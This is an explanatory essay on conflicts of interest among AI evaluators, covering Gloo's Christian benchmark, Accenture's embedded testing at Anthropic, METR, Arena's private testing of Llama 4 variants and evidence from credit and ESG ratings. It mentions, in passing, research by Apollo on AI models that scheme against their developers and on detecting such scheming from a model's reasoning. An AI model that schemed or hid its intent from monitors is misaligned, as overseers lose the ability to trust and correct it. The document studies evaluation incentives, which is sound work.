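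Steele Billings, the president of Gloo's AI business, also led the benchmark's development, according to Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?*, and he is an author of both papers. Gloo tells investors that the benchmark research informs the development of its products. Gloo's models could win without anyone cheating, because a company that defines a good answer and then trains models to give such answers should expect them to score well.

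For the June evaluation, Gloo tested every model without its guardrails, which removed its own products from the ranking. This is an improvement, but the December figures are still in Gloo's documentation and press release.

### Gloo's defence

Gloo's best reply is that every test of good advice has an outlook and that Gloo, unlike most evaluators, states its own. The Christian version of its benchmark has "Christian" in its name. Skytland and colleagues define "Christian", list the benchmark's weaknesses and say that nobody should use it to rank models as universally morally superior. The scores give a church that shares the outlook information it wants, while an atheist can ignore them or even prefer the lowest-scoring models.

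Benchmarks that look neutral contain moral positions. MMLU, one of the best-known tests of language models' knowledge, includes questions about which actions are clearly wrong "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". A model from any country loses marks for disagreeing with those standards, and few people who see an MMLU score know this. Gloo also uses these questions in its character dimension. Skytland and colleagues argue that a preference for personal autonomy and therapeutic language is just as much an outlook, which they call "procedural secularism".

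Their description of the models has some outside support. A study of 14 leading models found that they often left religious perspectives out of their answers to ethical dilemmas, according to Christianity Daily's *Study Finds AI Models Most Favor Agnosticism*. In Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values*, Skytland used financial advice as an example, saying that most models concentrate on saving money or maximising profits, whereas many churches also teach generosity.

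Gloo can also point out that somebody had to pay for the benchmark. Evaluators that charge fees mostly measure what exposes their clients to lawsuits and scandals, and a chatbot's failure to mention prayer creates neither risk. Without a company whose customers care about faith, there might have been much less measurement of how chatbots handle it. Gloo has published far more than most private evaluators, including the full rubric for the general version in 2025.

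The claim to openness is weaker for the Christian version. Gloo has not released its full set of questions or the models' raw answers, and it gives detailed scores only to researchers it has vetted. One reason is to stop developers from training their models to the test. But Gloo, which has the most to gain from a high score, is also a developer, and the secrecy does not stop it from training its own models to the test.

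### A secular vendor

A company with no religious outlook can also publish a benchmark that measures its selling point. Vectara, an American company, sells software that answers questions from a customer's own documents. It also publishes a leaderboard of how often language models make things up when they summarise a document, as scored by its own detection model. Vectara's customers need answers that are faithful to the documents they supply. Faithfulness in this sense is narrower than truthfulness, since a faithful summary repeats any false claims in the document.

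Vectara has the same kind of conflict of interest as Gloo, but its verdicts are easier to check. Anyone can compare a summary with its source document, and Vectara has released a version of its detector for others to run. Gloo's judges assess qualities such as whether an answer about suffering shows enough hope, which can't be checked against a document. The closest equivalent would be to ask a range of theologians and pastors to score the same answers that Gloo's judges scored, as Skytland and colleagues propose for future work.

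### Whether declaring the outlook removes the conflict

Gloo's defence addresses the charge that it covertly built its values into the benchmark, but its conflict of interest comes from its income. A charity with the same creed and nothing to sell could run an identical benchmark without that conflict, and Vectara has a conflict of interest without any creed. Knowing that the judges are Christian doesn't help readers work out whether Gloo would have published a result that made its own models look unnecessary.

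Gloo is open about its income too. Anyone who reads the press release can see that the company announcing the problem also sells a solution, and can discount its claims. But outsiders can't rerun the test, which makes the disclosure less useful because they can't tell how much to discount the claims.

Graham and Noble's findings roughly suggest what an evaluator without Gloo's products might recommend. They share much of Gloo's outlook and also found that models seldom give Christian answers by default. One of their main conclusions is that users urgently need to learn to write better prompts, which costs nothing, while Gloo concluded that its tuned models do better. This is only one comparison, and The Gospel Coalition has its own interests, including attracting grants, but the remedies differ as one would expect if income affected the advice.

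A fairly cheap experiment would show how much Gloo's tuning adds for its customers. Someone with no stake in the result could give the 807 questions to plain DeepSeek-R1, to the same model instructed to answer from a Christian perspective, and to Gloo's tuned version. Skytland and colleagues list the instruction as a subject for future research. If the instruction closed most of the gap between the plain and tuned models, churches would have much less reason to pay for tuning, so Gloo has little commercial incentive to run the experiment.

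## Conflicts of interest among AI evaluators

*Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (US Institute of Medicine, 2009) gives the standard definition of a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgment about a primary one. By this definition, Gloo has a conflict of interest even if every score it has published is accurate, because it would sell less tuning if a one-line instruction to a chatbot worked just as well.

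An AI evaluator's primary interest is an accurate finding. Its secondary interest might be a fee, a shareholding, the hope of a job or an invitation to test the next model. These are normal things to want. A conflict of interest is the risk that a secondary interest will bias the findings, so anyone who reads the contract can establish that a conflict exists without checking the findings.

If the maker of a hiring tool pays an auditor to check whether the tool is fair, the auditor has a conflict of interest, even if it correctly reports that the tool is fair. The auditor is biased if its judgments lean in one direction, which can have causes other than money, such as politics. It commits fraud only if it knows its report is false. An incompetent auditor also makes mistakes, but over many audits those should hurt clients about as often as they help them, whereas mistakes caused by a conflict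 of interest should mostly help clients. Capture is broader and occurs when a body that is supposed to check an industry comes to serve it, which can result from years of conflicts of interest or from shared friends and assumptions.

An evaluator that answers a charge of conflict by defending its honesty is therefore answering a different charge.

### Distortion without dishonesty

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that accountants usually believe the distorted reports they sign. They called the process "moral seduction". People readily accept evidence for a conclusion they want and look harder for faults in evidence against it. Accounting leaves room for this bias because many entries, such as the value of a doubtful debt, have no single right answer. An auditor who lets a small irregularity pass one year has a reason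 to pass a slightly larger one the next, because objecting would mean admitting the earlier mistake.

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) is mainly theoretical, but experiments support it. It describes one in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) rewarded people for accurate private estimates of a company's value. The estimates still leaned towards the side each person had been working for, which suggests that people believed what they had said in public.

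Unlike these experiments, real audits have reviewers and the threat of lawsuits. They also involve much larger fees and relationships that last for years. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

AI evaluators have at least as much room for judgment as accountants. They choose the prompts, the groups to compare, the threshold and how many attempts a model gets, often without an accepted standard for any of these. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading developers. It cites earlier research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, who tend to think about AI risks in similar ways. Evaluators with these ties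 could miss the same problems as their friends at the developer, even if they refused all payment.

### Paying the evaluator and picking it

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as free use of its models. Some assessors decline the compensation. OpenAI also says that payment never depends on the results.

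A flat fee keeps an evaluator's pay for a report from depending on its findings, but the evaluator still wants the client to hire it again, and the client can decide after reading the report. If the client paid the fee but somebody else chose the evaluator, a harsh report would put much less of the evaluator's future work at risk.

The largest such arrangement so far began in September 2026, when Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first evaluator to work inside the company. Accenture's staff will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic chose the evaluator and pays it directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*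 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, and said neither exists yet.

Accenture has other business with Anthropic. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Anthropic had already announced a commercial partnership between the two companies to help banks, drug developers and public agencies adopt Claude. Accenture could therefore lose consulting work, as well as displease a client, if it found that Claude was unsafe.

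On the day of the announcement, more than 100 people signed an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. According to the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), organisations working inside a developer should have no other significant commercial business with the leading AI companies. Accenture does not appear to meet this condition. Some of the signatories compete for this sort of work, so they have an interest in the rule too, but it is hard to think of a serious argument against it.

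The practical case for Accenture is that it has the staff to do a lot of testing and knows how companies use these models. It also earns most of its money from customers other than Anthropic, so it could survive losing this contract more easily than a small non-profit could survive losing its main funder. No findings from the partnership had appeared by early December 2026, so there is no evidence yet on whether its judgment suffers.

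### Evaluators that sell the remedy

Many of the auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed also rebuilt their clients' models, and Gloo sells model tuning. Scale AI is a larger example of an evaluator that also sells ways to improve models. It has ranked language models on its SEAL leaderboards since 2024, and its main business has been selling developers labelled data and human feedback for training such models. A developer that scores poorly can buy data from Scale AI to improve.

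A consultancy paid to approve a system has an incentive to find nothing wrong, but if it also hopes to sell repairs, it has an incentive to find many problems. These incentives don't cancel out, because the consultancy does best by approving the system overall while listing some fixable weaknesses. A conscientious auditor might honestly reach the same findings about an ordinary system, so nobody could tell from one report whether the evaluator was biased.

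Some of the specialists in dangerous behaviour are starting to sell products too. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, lists monitoring among its activities and invites website visitors to try a tool called Watcher. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, where their work would include studying whether anyone could detect a scheming model from its reasoning. A company with monitoring software to sell could benefit from an alarming answer. There is no evidence that this incentive has influenced Apollo's work, and Apollo was publishing research on scheming long before the pilot.

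### Depending on the company for access

METR, the non-profit that tests what new models can do on their own, raises money from donors but depends on the companies it assesses for access to their models. If a company refused access, METR could not use donations to buy it. Companies have also given METR free usage of their models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

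Companies can also control what assessors publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published require assessors to get written approval before publishing research from the work, and treat the contract's terms as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which are legitimate reasons. But an assessor who needs approval may also soften a criticism before submitting it, which would leave no record.

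METR's work for Anthropic shows how much control a developer can have over the published evidence, even when the evaluator is candid about it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to say when redactions mattered to its conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers could see how much was missing, but they still had to trust METR about what the missing evidence showed.

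METR has also used the access Anthropic gave it to contradict the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that Anthropic's staff survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse. In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

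These reviews are good evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company and still publish an unwelcome finding. They can't show how often evaluators withhold criticism, since dropped criticisms leave no record. METR is also unusual because donors fund it, and they are probably paying for its reputation for rigour.

In November OpenAI began its own programme of assessments inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). However, OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is a real improvement on a contract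 with secret terms.

Kalkar and colleagues object more broadly that evaluators working on these terms answer developers' questions rather than those of the hospitals, employers and other organisations that use AI. Two of the four authors are at Humane Intelligence PBC, which tests AI for such organisations, so the reform they prefer would bring their employer business. Their objection still seems right, because a developer that controls access can leave a value unmeasured just by not inviting anyone to measure it.

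### Developers that fund or own evaluators

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI published in November 2024. Epoch disclosed this only in December, on the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above any earlier model. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open about it.

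There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 the following April, it published a score of about 10%, a result unfavorable to its funder. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was false, because the version, the amount of computing and the set of problems all differed. Dave and colleagues point out that a developer that helps pay for a benchmark may also learn what scores well on it before its competitors do. FrontierMath tests mathematics, but a developer could fund a safety or fairness benchmark on the same terms.

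Owning part of an evaluator gives a developer more influence over it than funding it with a grant. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, whose chief executive left to lead Meta's AI work. Although the shares carried no votes, Meta is now the largest outside shareholder in a company that ranks Meta's models alongside those of its competitors. Some of those competitors reportedly cut back their business with Scale.

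A financial interest can also make an evaluator harsher. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, studies the inner workings of AI models, and Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) cited the investment as an example of an assessor's financial ties to a competitor of the company it assesses. As he acknowledges, the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. This interest would favour a finding that embarrasses OpenAI, and a rule that covered only payments from OpenAI would miss it.

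AI developers have been buying evaluation startups or hiring their teams. OpenAI hired the team behind Context.ai, which made tools for evaluating chatbots, in April 2025, and Anthropic hired much of the team at Humanloop, a similar company, that August. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for security flaws and other failures. Promptfoo's customers use it on many companies' models, so OpenAI would own a tool used to test its competitors' products. The core software is open source, so it would be hard to rig without somebody noticing. The purchases may matter more for the startups that remain independent, because their founders can now hope to sell to a company whose models they test.

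People also move between evaluators and AI companies. Citing METR's own disclosures, Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that one evaluator on METR's Anthropic assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR's checklist still recorded "No" for employment by the company because the question covered only current employees. Bak-Coleman also argues that many of the non-profit evaluators share founders, board members and donors with one another and with the AI industry, largely through the effective altruism movement, a philanthropic network concerned with risks from advanced AI.

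A non-profit evaluator's donors can have a secondary interest, most obviously when a donor holds shares in an AI developer. But funders in the AI safety movement mostly want evidence that AI is dangerous to be taken seriously, so they are unlikely to sponsor evaluations that hide a developer's problems. They could instead distort what evaluators look at. A donor worried about human extinction will pay for tests of scheming before tests of whether a chatbot gives worse answers in Swahili. Hiring from developers can also create a conflict of interest, but people who have worked at one know where to look for problems. Evaluators that refused to hire them would be more independent but quite possibly less effective.

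### Why a certifier might reveal almost nothing

Economists have studied what a profit-seeking evaluator would do if it were entirely honest. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, considered a monopoly certifier that can measure quality perfectly. The certifier sets a fee, decides in advance how much to disclose, and always follows its own rules.

Suppose a product's value to a buyer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. Sellers know what their product is worth but buyers don't, so buyers pay the average value of the products they think they might be getting.

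Suppose first that the certifier publishes each product's exact value and charges a fee of P. The worst products won't pay. If every seller above some cutoff c buys a certificate, an uncertified product sells for c/2, the average of those left over. A seller exactly at the cutoff is indifferent:

c − P = c/2, so c = 2P

The share of sellers who pay is 1 − 2P, and the certifier earns P(1 − 2P) per seller in the market. These earnings are highest at P = $0.25, where half of the sellers pay and the certifier earns an average of 12.5 cents per seller.

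Now suppose the certifier gives every paying seller the same certificate and discloses nothing else. If all of them pay, a certified product sells for the overall average, $0.50. Buyers assume the worst about a product without a certificate and offer nothing for it. Every seller will then pay up to $0.50 for a certificate, and the certifier earns four times as much as it did by publishing the truth. Buyers learn nothing from the certificate, and sellers pay only to avoid the suspicion that comes with not having one.

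Lizzeri's result depends on buyers being suspicious of uncertified products, and it has some exceptions. If some products are worth less than nothing, the certifier screens those out and reveals only that the rest passed. Competition between certifiers can also force them to disclose everything. AI evaluation is not a monopoly, since eleven auditors produced the New York hiring audits that Gerchick and colleagues found. Still, the model shows how a certifier can profit from passing every product without being dishonest. A "responsible AI" certificate that every paying customer eventually gets is close to Lizzeri's case, especially where large buyers refuse to deal with suppliers that lack one.

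### Shopping among honest raters

Competition among evaluators creates a different problem because it lets the customer choose which rating to publish. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models raters of financial assets who report honestly and whose errors average zero. The seller obtains several ratings and publishes the most favourable one. Investors take it at face value, so they pay too much.

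The size of the inflation is easy to work out if each rating equals the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The average excess of the best of n ratings over the truth is

σ × n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the standard normal density, Φ is the probability of a value below x, and the integral covers all values of x. For two ratings this comes to σ/√π.

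| Ratings obtained | Average excess of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 27 | 2.00σ |

If a fairness score has a typical error of 5 points, a company that buys five scores and publishes the highest will overstate its fairness by almost 6 points on average, even if every rater works honestly. The published score will be too high 31 times out of 32, because it is too low only if all five scores are too low. The second score adds 2.8 points to the average overstatement and the fifth adds only 0.7, so a company doesn't need to buy many.

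A buyer who knew there had been five ratings could subtract 1.16σ. Shopping works because the unpublished ratings stay secret, or because buyers don't think about them. Sellers also gain more from shopping when raters disagree more, which is why Skreta and Veldkamp expected more of it as financial assets became more complex. By the same reasoning, favorable ratings of a model's values should be easier to shop for than favorable ratings of its arithmetic. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often rank models quite differently, so a developer can probably find one that ranks its model well.

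### Twenty-seven private variants

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, provided the best-known AI example. Visitors to the site ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Arena uses millions of these votes to score each model, and developers advertise their rankings.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena had let a few large developers test models privately and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. In simulations from the same paper, cited by Dave and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points.

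Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model to check how much of a score could be luck. The copies scored 17 points apart, and several other models scored between them.

Applying the table's 2.00σ to Meta would overstate the role of luck, though, because Meta's 27 variants were different models and some of the spread in their scores reflected real differences between them. Arena's operators made this objection, arguing that a developer who builds several models and releases the best one has released a better model. If the developer releases that exact variant and the site scores it on new votes, the luck in the first score doesn't carry over either.

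The version of Llama 4 that reached second place on Arena's leaderboard was an experimental one tuned for conversation, which people couldn't download. When Arena tested the version that Meta had released to the public, it ranked about thirty places lower. The main distortion in this case was therefore publicity for an unreleased model, and selection among noisy scores was an additional problem.

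"The Leaderboard Illusion" (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Many of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had fared less well under Arena's system, so they also had a conflict of interest. The finding still appears to be correct.

Arena's conflict of interest has grown since then. Arena began as a university project, became a company in 2025 and started selling evaluations that September. It reported annualised revenue of about $30 million by the end of the year, and its customers include the developers it ranks. This revenue can't explain the private testing, which came first. At that stage Arena mainly needed developers to supply their newest models, because the site would have lost its visitors without them. The need for models was probably a stronger pressure than revenue,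 and Arena now depends on developers for both.

### A simulation of a captured evaluator

Dave and colleagues used their simulated market to explore what might happen if an evaluator became a business. Developers could pay to submit repeatedly and count only their best result. Paying developers also got an early indication of how new benchmarks would be scored, and some had extra money from a parent company to spend on submissions. The researchers compared runs with and without these changes. In some runs, simple rules made every decision, and in others, language models played the companies.

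The two methods gave opposite results for the effect on competition. Across 30 rule-based runs, market concentration rose by 0.041 on an index from 0 to 1, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. In two runs with language models, it fell by 0.029. Neither effect is established. In the same two runs, the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction widened by 0.011 and 0.008, as one would expect with best-of-several scoring built into the rules.

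In the language-model runs, one developer increased its market share by about eight percentage points while spending a smaller share of its budget on safety. Dave and colleagues suggest that paid submissions reward whichever company is best placed to fill the extra slots, however safe its models are. Two runs of a simulation can't show that this is true, but someone could test it on a real leaderboard by comparing developers' submission counts with how their models do elsewhere.

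### What happened when a rater changed who paid

Nobody has yet compared the findings of the same AI evaluator before and after its clients began to pay. Credit rating allows a similar comparison. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and for decades they made money by selling the grades to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

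*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the four-year gap between when Moody's and S&P began charging bond issuers for ratings. It compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from the 1970s, with Moody's as the benchmark. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P still charged investors. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

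The increase in S&P's ratings was confined to bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect larger fees or because the bond was of lower quality. This makes it less likely that ratings rose because issuers gave S&P better information once they were its customers. Better information should have lowered some ratings as well, and there is no obvious reason for it to follow the fees. The study covers a single change in one agency's business half a century ago, but a much cleaner historical test of how payment affects ratings is unlikely to exist. It also suggests that an evaluator may be quite accurate about most of its clients but lenient with the ones that matter most to it.

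The years before the 2008 financial crisis provide evidence on a larger scale. Banks bundled mortgages and other loans and sold each bundle in slices, of which the top slice was repaid first. They needed the highest rating, AAA, for as much of the bundle as possible. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which the US Congress set up, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

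That figure could reflect incompetence rather than a conflict of interest, since almost everyone underestimated how far house prices could fall. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) comes closer to separating the two by comparing one leading agency's ratings of 916 such bundles with the output of the agency's own statistical model. The agency often departed from the model in ways that enlarged the AAA slice. The adjustments were biggest where the model had allowed the smallest AAA slice, and the bundles with bigger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Until April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA ratings met only the agency's standard for AA, the next grade down.

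Good-faith corrections to a faulty model should have made an agency's ratings more accurate, but these adjustments made them less accurate and moved them in the direction customers wanted. The analysts who made the adjustments could well have believed that each exception was reasonable, which would fit Moore and colleagues' account.

### When reputation restrains a rater

The usual reply is that a rater's business depends entirely on its reputation. A favourable report for one client might bring in a fee, but if investors stop trusting the rater, its reports become worthless to every client. The big rating agencies made this argument themselves, and it held up fairly well for ordinary corporate bonds for most of a century.

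In the model in *Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009), reputation keeps a credit rating agency honest only if enough of its income comes from business other than rating complex products. Once those products bring in most of its income, the agency profits more by building a good reputation and then exploiting it to give inflated ratings. Before 2008, rating mortgage bundles had become a large part of the agencies' income.

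Competition can further weaken reputation as a check on certifiers. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines the growth of Fitch, a third rating agency. As Fitch gained ground in an industry, the ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting defaults. Lizzeri, by contrast, found that competition improves disclosure. The results probably differ because certifiers in his model compete under rules they have committed to, whereas the agencies could bend theirs for a customer who threatened to leave. An agency also has less reason to protect its reputation when it expects to earn less from it in future.

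AI evaluators face some of the same conditions as credit rating agencies, but their judgments are harder to check. A bond either pays or defaults, so investors eventually find out which agency was right. Buyers of AI evaluations seldom find out whether an evaluation was right, and most private audits never become public.

Frontier evaluators can also work for only a handful of developers, so losing one could mean losing a large share of the market. METR has less reason to worry about fees because donors support it, but it still needs access to developers' models. Accenture could lose Anthropic's contract with little effect on its revenue. By Mathis and colleagues' reasoning, it should be careful because a scandal would damage its much larger business, but part of that business is selling Claude to its clients.

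## Why ratings of corporate responsibility disagree, and whether AI ratings will too

An *ESG rating* scores a company on environmental, social and governance matters, such as its emissions, its treatment of workers and how its board operates. ESG ratings are more like AI evaluations than credit ratings are, because the rater has to decide what responsible conduct means before measuring it. The first ESG raters opened in the 1980s and sold to a small group of investors, including faith-based organisations. Their main customers are now mainstream investors, and economists have had time to study the ratings.

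Fund managers use the ratings to pick shares and to build funds they can sell as sustainable. Tayan's *ESG Ratings*, a Stanford review of the ratings industry, cites a survey in which 88% of investment professionals used ratings from outside firms. Firms that sell ratings include MSCI, best known for its stock market indexes; the data company Refinitiv; and Sustainalytics, owned by the fund-rating company Morningstar.

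Most raters estimate how much environmental and social problems could hurt a company's finances. MSCI's chief executive told Bloomberg Businessweek that ordinary investors "for sure don't understand that". Most individual investors probably assume that a high score means a company does little harm to the world. AI ratings could easily cause the same confusion. An insurer wants to know how likely a chatbot is to get its owner sued, while a parent wants to know whether it is good for a child. A seller could call a score for either question a safety rating.

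*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) contrasts ESG ratings with credit ratings. Creditworthiness fairly clearly means the probability that a borrower defaults, while ESG performance depends on values that differ and change. Companies report their finances under mature standards, but much of their ESG reporting is voluntary. Bond issuers pay for credit ratings, but investors pay for ESG ratings, so a company can't buy several ESG ratings and publish the best one. ESG ratings therefore show how far raters can disagree even without such rating shopping.

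### How far the raters disagree

Berg and colleagues compared six agencies' ratings of the 924 companies that all six covered in 2014. The agencies were KLD, MSCI, Refinitiv, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG (formerly Vigeo Eiris) and S&P Global (formerly RobecoSAM). The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99.

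A correlation is easier to picture as the chance that two raters agree on which of two randomly chosen companies is better. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and have correlation ρ, that chance is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Two ESG raters with the average correlation would agree about 68% of the time, compared with about 95% for two credit raters and 50% for coin flips.

The raters agreed least about governance, with an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.53 for the environment. They disagreed even about facts that anyone can look up, such as whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, where the correlation between scores was only 0.59. On lobbying, the correlation between Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG was negative, so companies that scored well with one tended to score badly with the other.

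### Scope, measurement and weight

To find out why the ratings differed, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and corruption, plus some indicators that only one agency used. They then treated each rating as a weighted sum:

R = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ

Each C is the company's score in one category, and each w is the weight the agency gives that category. The researchers estimated the weights from the data. The weighted sums accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in the real ratings, depending on the agency.

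Two raters' overall scores for the same company can differ because the raters include different categories, for example if only one of them considers lobbying. Berg and colleagues call this *scope* divergence. *Measurement* divergence occurs when the raters give different scores in the same category, for example because one judges labour practices by staff turnover and the other by the number of court cases. *Weight* divergence occurs when they attach different importance to the same category.

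On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. Most of the disagreement would have remained if all six raters had used the same weights, even though their priorities differed. KLD and Moody's ESG, for instance, had no overlap among their three most heavily weighted categories.

The exact split depends partly on how the researchers sorted the indicators. No two agencies used the same indicator, so a researcher who matched only identical indicators would attribute all the divergence to scope. Broader categories raised the measurement share to 60%, and another statistical method made scope about as important as measurement. Weight had a minor role in every version.

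The same arithmetic works for AI. Suppose two evaluators score a chatbot out of 100 and weight their categories equally.

| Category | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 80 | 60 |
| Privacy | 60 | 60 |
| Child safety | Not tested | 30 |
| Average | 70 | 50 |

On the two categories they share, A averages 70 and B averages 60, so ten points of the gap come from measurement. Including child safety lowers B's average from 60 to 50, so the other ten points come from scope. Including it also reduces the weight B gives fairness and privacy, which is counted here as part of scope but would be counted as weight under the formula used by Berg and colleagues. If A had instead given fairness three-quarters of the weight, its total would have been 75, and the additional five points would have come from weight.

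A buyer should treat these gaps differently. Someone buying a chatbot for an accounting firm loses nothing by ignoring the child safety score, and doing so removes half of the disagreement. But the buyer can't tell whether the chatbot's fairness is nearer to 80 or 60 without examining both tests.

### The rater effect

A rater who thinks well of a company overall tends to score it well in every category. Berg and colleagues call this the *rater effect*, and psychologists call it the halo effect. The company and the category explained 47% of the variation in category scores, and accounting for which rater had scored which company raised that to 62%.

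The study doesn't establish the cause. Agencies often assign analysts by company rather than by category, so an analyst's overall impression of a company could influence every score they give it. Some raters also don't allow a good score on a question the company leaves unanswered, which would lower an uncooperative company's scores across categories. Berg and colleagues suggest commercial incentives as a possible cause but did not test for them.

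An evaluator of AI could have a similar problem if one person, or one language model, scores a chatbot's fairness, privacy and honesty together. A polite, fluent answer might get higher scores on all three. Assigning each category to a different person would reduce this risk, but separate copies of a language model could all overrate polite answers.

Raters also treat missing data differently. When a company doesn't report a figure, MSCI appears to assume that the company is average for its industry, according to Tayan, while FTSE Russell assumes the worst. Two raters with identical views could therefore give very different scores to a company that discloses little. AI ratings contain such guesses too. In the illustrative scorecard in *EvalSafetyGap*, which covers ten models on seven indicators, 13 of the 70 entries are estimates.

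Raters can also disagree because they compare a company with different rivals. *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) points out that raters grade companies relative to their industry but classify industries differently. One rater could score an energy company well against oil producers while another scores it poorly against wind farm operators, even if they agree on its emissions.

### Whether commercial ties move the scores

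Investors pay for ESG ratings, but a rater's parent company may have other customers. In 2019 Moody's agreed to buy a majority stake in Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought RobecoSAM's ESG rating business. Companies that already paid Moody's or S&P for credit ratings became indirect clients of an ESG rater they had not chosen.

*Do commercial ties influence ESG ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) uses these takeovers as a natural experiment, comparing how ESG ratings changed after them for credit-rating clients and for other companies. It uses ratings of the same companies from Refinitiv, MSCI and Sustainalytics as a reference, which should cancel out real improvements that every rater could see.

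After the takeovers, clients' ratings rose by 17.16% of a standard deviation, according to a research brief on the paper by Li and colleagues, which covered more than 25,000 ratings. If scores follow a bell curve, that increase would move a company from the middle of the ranking to about the 57th percentile. The increase was larger for companies that did more credit-rating business with the parent company and smaller for those with more transparent ESG reporting.

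The ratings became worse at predicting future ESG news. They should have become better if the credit-rating side was passing on useful information about clients it knew well. Client companies also issued more green bonds, and the higher ratings helped Moody's and S&P keep their credit-rating business. Li and colleagues think the pressure could have come from direct orders or from a corporate culture of pleasing clients, and they didn't try to establish which.

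Shared ownership seems to have a similar effect. Tang, Yan and Yao (2025), in *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, studied "sister firms", companies that share a major shareholder with the rater. That shareholder profits when high ESG ratings for these companies attract money to its funds. When a change in the rater's ownership made a company a sister firm, the rater upgraded it, while other raters' scores for it stayed the same. The upgrades were larger where the shared owner had more influence over the rater.

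Tang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to owners passing on favourable information of little financial importance. But sister firms with high initial ratings later had worse ESG performance, which is hard to explain if the rater had only learned more about them. Tang and colleagues warn against assuming that other raters behave the same way, because their main analysis covered only KLD over a fairly short period.

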